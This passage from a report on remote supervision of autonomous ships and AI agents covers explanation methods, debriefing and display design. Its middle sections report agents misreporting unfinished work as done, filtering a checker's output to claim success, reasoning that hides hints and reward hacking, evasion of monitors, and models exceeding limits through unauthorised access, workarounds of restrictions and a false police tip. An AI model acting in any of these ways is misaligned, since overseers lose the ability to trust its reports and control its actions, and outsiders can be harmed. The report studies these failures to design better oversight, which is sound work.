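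The formal version comes from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A planning model *M* contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the conditions, effects and cost of each action. *M*ᴿ is the robot's model and *M*ᴴ is the person's version of it. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal. The robot chooses a plan that is cheapest in its own model:

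*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*ᴿ)

An explanation is a set of corrections to *M*ᴴ, all consistent with *M*ᴿ. They produce an updated model *M*′ in which the plan comes closer to being the cheapest. The explanation is complete if

*C*(π, *M*′) = *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*′)

A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest corrections.

In their example, a Fetch robot has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot may topple if it moves with its arm out expects only three steps, without the tuck. After a single correction to the person's model, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in, the shortest possible plan also has four steps, and the robot's plan makes sense.

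An explanation this short can fail once the person learns more about the robot. The robot also has to crouch before it moves, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch automatically. If the person later learns only that moving requires crouching, the plan seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer type of explanation that remains valid after any later correction. It would suit a supervisor who works with the same ship for months and learns a little more of its reasoning at every check. A debrief is a good time to give it.

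How much this approach shortens explanations depends on the task. In Chakraborti and colleagues' computer tests, the two models differed in ten places in two of the problem types, and one to three corrections were enough. In the third type, logistics, they differed in five places, and the shortest complete explanation needed four or five corrections. For one problem, the search for the shortest explanation took almost two hours. A search that long would be useless during a half-minute check but might be acceptable overnight.

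The calculations assume that the software knows what the person believes. A shore centre could record what was on the screen at the supervisor's last check, but that record would show only what the supervisor had a chance to learn. The shortest explanation is also not necessarily the most helpful. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations can be equally short, and people value them differently.

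*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes another method, in which a person questions a plan by adding a constraint. In a debrief, the supervisor of Ship B could ask what would have happened if the ship had slowed down at 2:05, and the software would plan again with that constraint. This method depends less on guessing what the supervisor believes, but the supervisor has to know enough to ask a good question.

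### What human teams show

Most support for displaced transparency comes from human teams. Miller cites a 1999 experiment by Entin and Serfaty as evidence that high-performing teams often communicate less, and less explicitly, than others. Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, describes what is probably the same experiment. Sixty military officers, in command teams of five, worked in a simulated naval combat centre. Training in adapting to stress improved the teams' performance, especially in the most stressful conditions. Their communication also changed markedly, as members began to anticipate what their colleagues would need.

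Researchers often measure this with an anticipation ratio, which compares how often people send information unprompted with how often they ask for it. Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues (2016) summarise several studies in which teams that anticipated one another's needs performed better. These findings support choosing messages based on what a teammate is about to do, rather than simply sending fewer.

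In contrast, a 1990 study of airline cockpits by Judith Orasanu, reviewed in *Analysis of Team Communications* (Hutchins, Hocevar and Kemple, 1999), found that captains of the better crews stated more of their plans and intentions, gave more explanations and issued more warnings. The two sets of results may be compatible if the timing of communication matters more than its quantity. Other research in the same review found that teams coped better with heavy workloads after learning skills such as planning ahead and using idle periods. Hutchins and colleagues also found, in preliminary results of their own, that low-scoring teams rarely used standard phrasing, which one-word reports such as "Monitoring" depend on.

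Practising departures from the plan may be more useful than knowing the plan. In *Training adaptive teams*, 26 teams flew simulated uninhabited aircraft after one of three kinds of training. Teams that had trained with deliberate disruptions handled new situations better than teams whose training aimed to build shared knowledge. For a shore centre, this suggests spending part of the briefing on a lost link or a closed channel instead of going through the normal route twice.

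The evidence on debriefing is more extensive. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, which they describe as about 25 per cent. That percentage probably refers to a gain in percentile rank rather than output, since an effect of that size moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 75th if scores follow a normal distribution. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real settings.

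The Australian Catholic University (ACU) gives this meta-analysis only a modest quality rating because the underlying studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies found a larger effect of 0.79 across several training outcomes, but ACU rates its quality even lower, partly because its checks for publication bias gave mixed results.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 analysis counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked actively on specific events, aimed to learn rather than assign blame, and drew on more than one source of information. Reading an agent's report would not qualify. Ship B's supervisor could come close to a debrief by replaying the approach to the emergency stop, saying what they would have done, and comparing the ship's account with the radar recording. They could then decide whether to change the ship's instructions.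 Even then, the 25 per cent figure comes from people debriefing people, and nobody knows how much of it would carry over to debriefs with an agent.

### Few tests with autonomous agents

Few studies have tested displaced transparency directly. No published experiment seems to have compared how well people supervise an agent when they get the same explanation of it before, during or after its work.

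Miller makes testable predictions but has not tested them. In the proposed experiment, a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms along a corridor. The researchers would vary whether the person and the robot agree about where the kits are and how the robot chooses between them. Miller predicts that people who have reconciled their model with the robot's beforehand will need less time, effort and communication to reach the same awareness, and will predict the robot's behavior better even when something unplanned happens. Inknowvation, a database of US research awards to small companies, describes a funded follow-up called REFLECT, which was intended to produce tools for explaining automation during design, training, planning and debriefing. The description includes no results.

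*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a sequel to the 2017 paper, reports the closest experimental test of this mechanism. In it, 27 people acted as the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each saw 12 maps that might be out of date, along with the robot's planned route, and judged whether the route was the best one. They could give up a few points for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map. Those who asked for one usually judged the route correctly. So people can use an explanation that contains only differences, at least when the differences are blocked corridors on a map. Participants had the map and the explanation in front of them as they decided, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered the corrections an hour later.

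In the same study, the robot had to follow less efficient plans to avoid explaining itself. When it followed its own best plan, the plan had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already looked best on the person's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. These averages come from different sets of maps, so they are only roughly comparable. People still requested explanations for about a third of the plans that matched their own map, which suggests that behaving as expected does not remove all doubt.

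An explanation can be shorter in a debriefing than before the work, because the outcome supplies part of it. If a robot drives through a corridor that the map shows as blocked, anyone watching can conclude that the corridor was clear. A supervisor who was away needs to see the robot's track to conclude the same. The track shows only that the route was possible, so the robot still has to explain why that route was better than the others.

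### Stale plans, silence and late debriefs

Plans go out of date, and a supervisor who trusts an old one may be worse off than one who knows they have no information. Miller admits that the supervisor can't see a departure from the plan without further communication, but argues that even a failed plan gives both sides a common starting point, so the message that corrects it can be short. This depends on the message getting through. Miller quotes Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything", and leaves open how much planning is worth the effort.

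Forgetting causes a similar problem. A supervisor who hears three voyage plans at eight in the morning may confuse two of them by the afternoon. The panel for each ship should therefore show the agreed plan beside the current status, which requires far less reading than a second explanation.

If agents report only departures from the plan, silence may mean that the ship is on course, that it has failed to detect a problem, or that its message has not arrived. Suppose Ship C departs from its plan in 2 per cent of hours and reports nine out of ten of those departures. After an hour of silence on a working link, the chance that it is off its plan is about 0.2 per cent. If the link was down for the whole hour, the chance is still 2 per cent because the silence carries no information. Miller suggests that occasional confirmations may be useful redundancy, but they seem necessary here because without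 them the supervisor cannot tell whether a silent ship is still connected.

Debriefs come too late to change the task they cover, as Miller concedes. They are useful for later missions with the same agent. A supervisor who learns that an agent tends to favour speed can predict that it will leave early when the evidence of a target is ambiguous. This assumes that the agent will behave the same way next time, but a software update can suddenly change its behaviour. After an update, the next briefing should cover which lessons from earlier debriefs no longer apply.

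Miller also warns that shared understanding can turn into groupthink or the gradual acceptance of unsafe practice. If the supervisor assumes that fishing boats give way and the planning software is built on the same assumption, neither will flag a route that depends on it. Someone who did not take part in the planning may be more likely to notice the assumption.

### Working without contact

Advance explanation helps most during long gaps in communication, when no live display can reach the supervisor. Before Ship C loses its link, the two sides can agree on reporting points, which are times or places where the ship reports even if all is well. Each reporting point needs an allowed delay and a planned response to a missed report. For example, Ship C might be due to report at 4:00, with a ten-minute margin. If no report has arrived by 4:10, the supervisor would ask a nearby vessel to look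 for the ship, and the ship, having received no confirmation, would start its fallback.

One missed report may mean little. If one in ten reports fails for harmless reasons, two in a row would fail one time in a hundred, provided the failures were independent. They often aren't, because a single satellite outage can block both reports. So the supervisor should be able to see whether other ships in the same area have also missed reports.

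Between reporting points, the ship needs to report only if it crosses agreed limits, such as being more than a mile off its route or fifteen minutes late. Under these limits alone, Ship B would not have reported its emergency stop, which lasted about ten minutes. The agreement should therefore also list events that always require a message, including any emergency manoeuvre, and the ship should store those messages until it can send them.

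Running a copy of the ship's software ashore would take advance explanation further. Porathe reasons in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) that two identical systems with the same information should make the same decisions. While the link works, the copy receives all the data that the ship's system receives. After the link fails, the copy keeps calculating what the ship would do, and it might also receive position signals relayed by other vessels or coastal radio. The supervisor therefore sees a prediction based on the ship's own rules. This prediction could include turns and stops that a straight line on the chart would miss.

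Those rules matter because the ship makes the final decisions while it is out of contact. Porathe wants it to choose the action with the least risk in the circumstances. In mid-ocean, with no vessel within 30 nautical miles, it might continue for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it might check for traffic, leave the lane and then hold its position or anchor, while broadcasting a recorded message. Porathe suggests the copy for short interruptions, based on desk research that included no tests with operators.

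The copy goes wrong faster if the ship's decisions change. An unexpected current of half a knot puts the predicted position a third of a mile out after forty minutes. But if the ship detects a fishing boat that transmits no signal and stops soon after losing contact, while the copy continues at 12 knots, the error after forty minutes is close to eight miles. The display could show the alternative routes that the ship would take if it met traffic or a fault, since a circle that grows steadily around the predicted position would not represent this difference well.

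The copy is most misleading when the cause of the outage also affects the ship. A power failure could cut the link and stop the engines while the copy ashore kept showing a working vessel on course. The copy also has the same programming errors as the original, so the fact that it produces the ship's last known plan is no evidence that the plan was safe.

When contact returns, the software ashore can compare the copy's decisions with the ship's. A supervisor who has been relying on the copy will have misunderstood the ship from the first decision on which the two differ, so the ship's explanation should begin there.

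## Whether the agent's reports are accurate

A supervisor who sees Ship B brake for a fishing boat can check the ship's report of the stop, but one who returns at 2:40 may have nothing to compare it with. They will then believe any mistakes in the report. A change log helps people catch up quickly only if its entries are accurate, and a false explanation does more damage if it makes people more likely to agree.

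Reports can mislead in at least four ways, none of which requires any intention to deceive:

| Failure | Example on Ship B | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date data | The screen shows the ship's 2:10 position as if it were current | The time of the measurement |
| A commanded state shown as an achieved one | The screen shows "stopped" because the ship has ordered its engines to stop | The measured speed |
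| An omission | The report covers the route and arrival time but leaves out the emergency stop | A full record kept by separate software |
| A plausible but false account of reasons | The ship reports that it slowed to save fuel, when in fact its radar had lost a target | Running the decision again without the lost target |

A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. A time stamp, for instance, will not reveal a missing event.

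### A light that showed an order

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed. About ten seconds later, the control system cut power to the valve to close it, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Engineers had wired the light to the valve's power supply, so it showed the control system's command rather than the valve's actual position.

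Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. Other clues included a hot pipe downstream of the valve, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a high temperature there seemed normal. The shift supervisor who finally had a backup valve closed had arrived partway through the accident. A newcomer can have an advantage over people who have spent two hours interpreting every reading to fit a mistaken idea, but only if independent readings are available, and the supervisor of an uncrewed ship may have only the ship's own summary.

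Coding agents make a similar mistake when they treat finishing a command as finishing the job. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user was waiting for an update to a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a shared codebase. The agent had uploaded its work to the main copy of the code, but the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so it had not changed. Each command had succeeded, so a list of successful commands would have looked reassuring. The user found the problem by looking at the pull request.

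In another case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running. A status report on software therefore needs the version number as well as the time of the check, because even a recent check may have tested the wrong version.

People can also mistake an intended safeguard for a working one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. Each model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A status line reading "isolated" would have been as misleading as the light at Three Mile Island if the line had reflected only the intended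 setting. An automatic attempt to reach an outside address would have revealed the connection.

### Unfinished work reported as done

Yang and colleagues also compared such reports with the record of the work, using a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 57 (13 per cent) contained three or more. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the number of reports containing something false may be lower than 162.

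The researchers examined 339 claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. These cases include only mistakes that users caught, so they may leave out faults that appear only under rare conditions and can go unnoticed for months.

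Dealing with a disputed claim took a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time and a mean of 12.7, not counting the time users spent reading and typing. Mistakes can also spread, because an agent that resumes a long job relies on notes from earlier sessions. If each report has a 37 per cent chance of containing a bad claim, and those chances are independent, there is only about a one in four chance that three reports in a row contain no bad claims.

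A more controlled test appears in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Researchers asked agents based on six frontier models to review sets of files, then checked whether they had looked at all of them. In 67.9 per cent of runs the agent missed at least one file, even though seeing a single line was enough for a file to count. Among these incomplete runs, 52.8 per cent of reports explicitly claimed a complete review, and another 27.5 per cent did not disclose the gap. In terms of 100 runs, the results look like this:

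| What the agent did | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Looked at every file | 32 |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 36 |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 19 |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 13 |

If the agents in this test never reported a gap that wasn't there, 87 of these reports would mention no gap. Only 32 of those (37 per cent) would describe a complete review, and the other 55 would omit a gap.

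The problem was worse when an agent delegated parts of the review to other agents. Depending on the model, agents did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of these incomplete reviews. This may be because the delegating agent is itself an absent supervisor and can rely only on its helpers' reports.

The paper suggests that training may reward agents for appearing to have completed their work. If graders prefer reports of full coverage to reports with acknowledged gaps, training penalises agents for acknowledging gaps. A shore centre could create the same pressure by ranking ships, or the companies that program them, on how few problems they report.

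Users' complaints provide broader but weaker evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported after delegating work to agents. About 10 per cent involved a false account of the agent's actions, and 3 per cent a false account of the state of the system it was working in. In one example, an agent misreported its changes to 15 files, and the user later discovered that one of them had not been updated. The percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and exclude false reports that nobody discovered.

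### Reasons that did not decide the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents often show it to the user. Feng and colleagues point out that the written reasoning helps oversight only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone, because an invented reason can sound as sensible as the real one.

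Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by changing something that might influence its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched its answer to that option, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation may still omit what influenced the answer.

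The same paper describes models trained on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an ordinary argument for the answer.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025). When they changed hints so that the model had to work through several steps to use them, the hints appeared in its written reasoning. The models could hide these steps from a monitoring program only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

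Both experiments used models from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. However, their results suggest that a returning supervisor is at a particular disadvantage. A supervisor with half a minute will probably read a summary that the agent wrote after finishing, and the agent did not need that summary to do the task. What the agent wrote while working may reveal more, but it is far too long to read in that time.

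Recent reports by coding agents also contain false or unfounded explanations. Yang and colleagues classified 42 of their 339 claims as faulty technical explanations, and in 25 of these the agent gave a cause that the evidence did not establish. In one case, a helper agent suggested that part of an audio program might not be receiving sound, and the final report presented this as a definite cause. A supervisor who reads only the final report cannot tell that the explanation began as a guess.

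An agent can also give its real reason and still be wrong about the situation. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, The Next Web's article about the security tests, attributes the incidents to the models believing what they had been told about the simulation. If a model had said it attacked a website because the website was simulated, it could have been sincere, even though the website was real. Supervisors therefore have to check even faithful reasoning against the outside world.

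### Events a report must never leave out

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the site did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

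Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

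The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention forms. An agent told to report every breach of its instructions could therefore have left out the tip if it did not consider the tip destructive. A report that the agent had "completed the contact form" would also have been accurate, but nobody reading it would have learned that the form went to a homicide investigation.

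The other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) help show what a mandatory list should contain. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In most cases, the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

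These cases suggest that the type of action should determine what gets reported, rather than the agent's opinion of its importance. A report should always include anything the agent sent to outsiders or changed on their systems, any restriction it worked around, any access it used without permission, and any action it cannot undo. It should name the recipient and include the content, since "one form submitted" could describe a hotel enquiry or a false witness statement. For Ship B, the list would include promises to other vessels by radio and any departure from its permitted area, as well as emergency manoeuvres.

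This rule could produce a long list, because even a search box is a form. Software could group routine searches into one line and give a separate line to each message that a person or public body might act on. The grouping would need checking, because if the software misclassified a tip form as a search box, the tip would be grouped with the routine searches.

Keeping a complete log does not ensure that reviewers will find an incident. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the false tip was in Anthropic's logs all along, but the company's review first concentrated on cybersecurity tests and looked for more severe incidents. In its earlier search for security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August it found a further incident in that set, dating from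 January. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts, of which a first automated scan selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude.

Nobody can read that many transcripts, so the software has to send mandatory events to a person when they happen. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. Its new tools blocked every case in the October report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the tools would stop a new kind of mistake.

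### Checking the agent's account

A display can base the status it shows on instruments, logs and tests instead of the agent's own account. After the Three Mile Island accident, US regulators required nuclear plants to show the actual position of relief valves. Similarly, a ship's display could show the ordered speed beside the measured speed and mark a stop as complete only when the measured speed reaches zero.

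Logs and tests can also be misleading, especially if the agent chooses or edits them. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code-checking program but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". It then reported "All clean", although the remaining line showed only that the check had run. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records and hid a code change. A separate program should therefore record the full output somewhere the agent cannot change it.

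Linking each claim to its evidence lets a supervisor check the claims that matter most, but the link has to lead to evidence for that particular claim. In the pull-request case, a link from "Done" to the 225 passing tests would have made the false report more convincing, while a link to the pull request would have shown that it was false. Links cannot help with an omission, because there is no claim to attach them to.

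A second system can do the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports. They compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad claims it flagged | 87% | 60% |
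| Share of its flags that were correct | 91% | 79% |

Judging from these scores, roughly 20 per cent of all claims were bad, compared with only about 3 per cent of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag. An average report contained about six claims, so if the remaining errors were spread evenly, nearly one in five reports without any flags would still contain a bad claim. The true share is probably lower, because bad claims tend to occur together.

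FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged one claim, that installing some software had created a particular file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the installation normally creates it. Too many such flags would have the same effect as false alarms.

The detector starts from the claims in a report, so it is poorly suited to finding what the report leaves out. A separate system that writes the whole summary from the original record could include those missing events. But it could also leave things out, and if it uses the same model as the agent, it may misread the evidence in the same way. Fixed rules should therefore select the mandatory events, without relying on either system's judgement.

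Showing the age of data is simpler, but a summary often combines data of several ages. If the software writes a summary at 2:40 using a radar picture from 2:38 and an engine reading from 2:05, labeling the whole summary 2:40 would make the engine reading look current. Each statement needs to show the time of the oldest measurement it relies on. Supervisors would still miss a sensor stuck on an old value if its readings carried new time stamps.

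Finally, the display needs an "unknown" state. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims (14 per cent) because the work records did not establish the relevant facts. In such cases, a display that offers only "normal" and "fault" has to show one of them without knowing which is correct. If Ship B's speed sensor fails after it orders a stop, the screen should show "Stop ordered at 2:15, speed unknown". It should also suggest a way to find out the speed, such as asking a nearby vessel, because supervisors will soon ignore an "unknown" that they can do nothing about.

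The same applies to a software agent's sandbox. Feng and colleagues suggest showing the sandbox's age and any signs that activity has leaked out, but they warn that poor measures could make a broken sandbox look healthy. It would be safer to show the sandbox's condition as unknown until it passes a test of its limits, and again once that test is too old.

### What developers think the agent built

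People can misunderstand an agent's work even if every report is accurate. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compared what 14 programmers believed about an agent's code with what the code did. Programmers using the paper's system, Aporia, answer yes-or-no questions about a program's design before Aporia writes the code. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and creates tests for each decision.

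Each participant spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 on another with Claude Code. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks involved a website for managing conference papers, and one was to control who could see each paper's details. Afterwards, without looking at the code or the website, participants had to describe the rules they had put in place.

On average, 12.1 per cent of the rules that participants described conflicted with the code when they used Claude Code, compared with 4.7 per cent when they used Aporia. After adjusting for the task and the order of the tools, such conflicts were an estimated 79 per cent less likely with Aporia (95 per cent interval 45 to 92 per cent). One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF of any paper. A brief report that access control was in place would not have revealed that mistake.

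Participants also rated their confidence before and after describing their designs. The two ratings correlated more strongly for designs made with Aporia (0.70) than for those made with Claude Code (0.26). Seven people voiced doubts about their Claude Code designs while answering the questions, which suggests that some had approved the work without thinking it through. With only 14 participants, though, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance.

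Participants used Aporia's evidence less than the researchers had expected. They rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 did not always engage with the tests that either tool produced. One participant saw the tests as a way for the agent to check itself. Supervisors may not always open links from claims to evidence either, so the most important evidence should be visible without a click. For Ship B's stop, that could be a small graph of its measured speed.

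The better understanding probably came partly from making decisions, not just from having a good list of them. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and some returned to the list to check what they had chosen. A shore supervisor could use a similar list on return to compare the rules they had set for Ship B with what its instruments recorded. But Aporia's participants were present throughout and answered the questions straight after each task, so the study does not show how much they would have remembered after an hour of other work.

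## Designing and testing a display for three ships

A company building a display for the three-ship supervisor can start from the decisions the supervisor has to make. Information that affects none of those decisions only gives the supervisor more to read.

### From decisions to screens

The first step is to list the decisions a supervisor has to make, how long each one can take and what information it requires. The times here are invented, and a real company would find the real times by watching and interviewing supervisors.

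| Decision | Time available | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can all three ships sail on until the next check? | Half a minute | Progress against the plan, age of the data, when each ship next needs attention |
| Does anything that happened since the last check call for action? | A few minutes | Significant events, assumptions that no longer hold, gaps in the record |
| Should a ship carry out the turn it has planned? | Six minutes | The plan and its deadline, predicted clearances, evidence, alternatives |
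| What should Ship C do while it is out of contact? | Until the link closes at 3:20 | Route, weather ahead, fallback, which commands have arrived |
| Which port should Ship A use? | From 3:00 to 5:00 | The ship's recommendation and reason, the ports' own berth schedules |
| What risks may each ship take on this voyage? | The day before departure | Priorities, limits, a fallback for each stage |

The designer then takes each item of information and works through these questions, stopping at the first "yes":

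1. Might the supervisor have to act on it before the next check? Put it in the alarm.
2. Does every routine check depend on it? Put it in the first look.
3. Did it happen or change since the last check, and could it affect a decision? Put it in the catch-up view.
4. Can the supervisor learn it before departure, and will it stay true at sea? Put it in the voyage briefing.
5. If none of these applies, put it in the detailed view, one click away.

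Designers can use the late-detection calculation to decide which events need an alarm. An event needs one if waiting for the next check would leave the supervisor too little time to understand it and respond. With checks every 20 minutes, a turn that a ship will make in six minutes needs an alarm, but a fuel shortfall five hours ahead does not.

| Place | Items |
|---|---|
| Alarm | A turn due before the next check, its deadline, clearances, evidence and alternatives; a missed report from Ship C |
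| First look | Progress against the plan, age of the data, the next time to look, any decision still open |
| Catch-up view | Emergency stops, failed assumptions, gaps in the record, commands that have or have not arrived |
| Voyage briefing | Priorities, limits, the fallback for each stage |
| Detailed view | Full radar picture, engine readings, rejected routes, weather forecasts, berth schedules |

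Some items need a second, shorter form elsewhere. For example, the briefing explains Ship C's fallback in full, and an alarm repeats it in one line. The port recommendation starts as an open decision in the first look and becomes an alarm at 4:45 if nobody has answered it.

A half-minute check leaves room for about thirty words per ship. At 2:40 the first look might contain the following:

| Ship | Now | Since 2:00 | Look again by |
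|---|---|---|---|
| A | On plan. Data 8 seconds old | No significant change | 3:30, busy traffic lane |
| B | On course, 10 minutes late. Data 5 seconds old | Emergency stop, 2:15 to 2:25 | 3:00, fishing boats ahead |
| C | On plan. Data 20 seconds old | No reports, 2:10 to 2:25 | 3:20, link closes |

That is about fifty words. The supervisor can dismiss Ship A within seconds and spend the rest of the visit on Ship B's stop.

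### The order of an explanation

This procedure puts a planned turn in the alarm but doesn't specify what the supervisor should read first. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) derives a reading order from a four-stage model of human information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action.

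An earlier task analysis had listed what a supervisor might need to know, but not how much of it to show or when, so the designers used the model to sort the list into layers.

A collision-avoidance system works from sensor data to action, but van de Merwe and colleagues present the layers in nearly the opposite order. They reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The display therefore begins with the decision, and the supervisor can work back through the analysis to the input data. Implementation has no separate layer because the system is only carrying out the decision.

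Their example is a radar picture of a ship meeting another head-on. The decision layer shows a 12-degree turn to starboard, the planned track for the next three six-minute steps, and a label indicating that the ship intends to give way. The analysis layer shows the vessel on a collision course in red and another vessel that matters during the turn in orange. It also marks where the ship has room to manoeuvre and lists what the system considered in choosing a safe speed. The input layer identifies every vessel the system has detected and shows the condition of its sensors.

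Two navigators reviewed five traffic situations with these layers and explained aloud how they thought the system would resolve each one. The argument for starting with the decision rather than the sensors is sensible, but neither this review nor the later experiment with 34 navigators appears to have tested whether it works better.

The layers describe only the present encounter, so they suit the alarm and the detailed view, but the catch-up view needs a change log.

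### Laying out the screens

*Remote Supervision of Autonomous Ships* (Braseth, Kaarstad and Høstmark, 2023) proposes principles for the screens as a whole. It covers what information supervisors need, how to present it so that they grasp the overall picture quickly, and how graphics can help them look ahead. The principles draw on earlier simulator studies and a workshop with experienced navigators. Since they are not meant for any particular display, they are more useful for criticising a draft than for deciding where an item goes. For instance, the first look above gives the next time to check each ship but does little to help a supervisor picture where the ships will be by then. A small chart beside each row would help.

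*Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, presents a much more specific design for ferries in Gothenburg. One wide screen shows the fleet on a map of the river. Another shows a single case that needs attention, with the evidence, the system's recommendation and the possible responses. Five smaller screens each follow one ferry. An earlier draft spread command buttons over several screens, which made it harder to distinguish watching a vessel from acting on it. In the final version, the operator reviews evidence and responds on the case screen, and the five small screens accept no commands.

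The prototype has four alert levels. The operator should know about an "Info" event, watch a "Caution", make a decision about a "Warning" and act on a "Critical" alert. The prototype normally logs routine departures and dockings without asking the operator for approval. Its buttons name the action, as in "Hold Departure", because the operator cannot tell from "Confirm" what will change.

Only two people have reviewed the prototype, and both belonged to the ferry project. They could follow its overall logic but found text that was too small, colours that were unclear, and information cards that looked like buttons. Some information also differed between the two main screens. This would be a serious fault in the three-ship display, because a supervisor who had just returned to it could not tell which screen was right.

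*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) reports interviews and site visits in which 44 maritime professionals described work on board and ashore. Experts and experienced mariners warned of a "carryover effect", in which an operator applies what they know about one vessel to another. At one remote centre, each workstation had up to 13 screens. Engineers on a hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. These findings suggest that the three-ship display should also make it obvious which ship is on the screen, and that each alarm should show the measurement that triggered it.

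*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes a display that estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains and when, to avoid overloading operators and help them take over in time. The proposal is a framework based on a review of 100 studies, not a tested display. The measurements reviewed include brain activity, which would be of little use while the supervisor is in another room. A simpler version could use only the time of the supervisor's last visit and whether they are on the telephone. It should change how much information appears but keep each item in its usual place.

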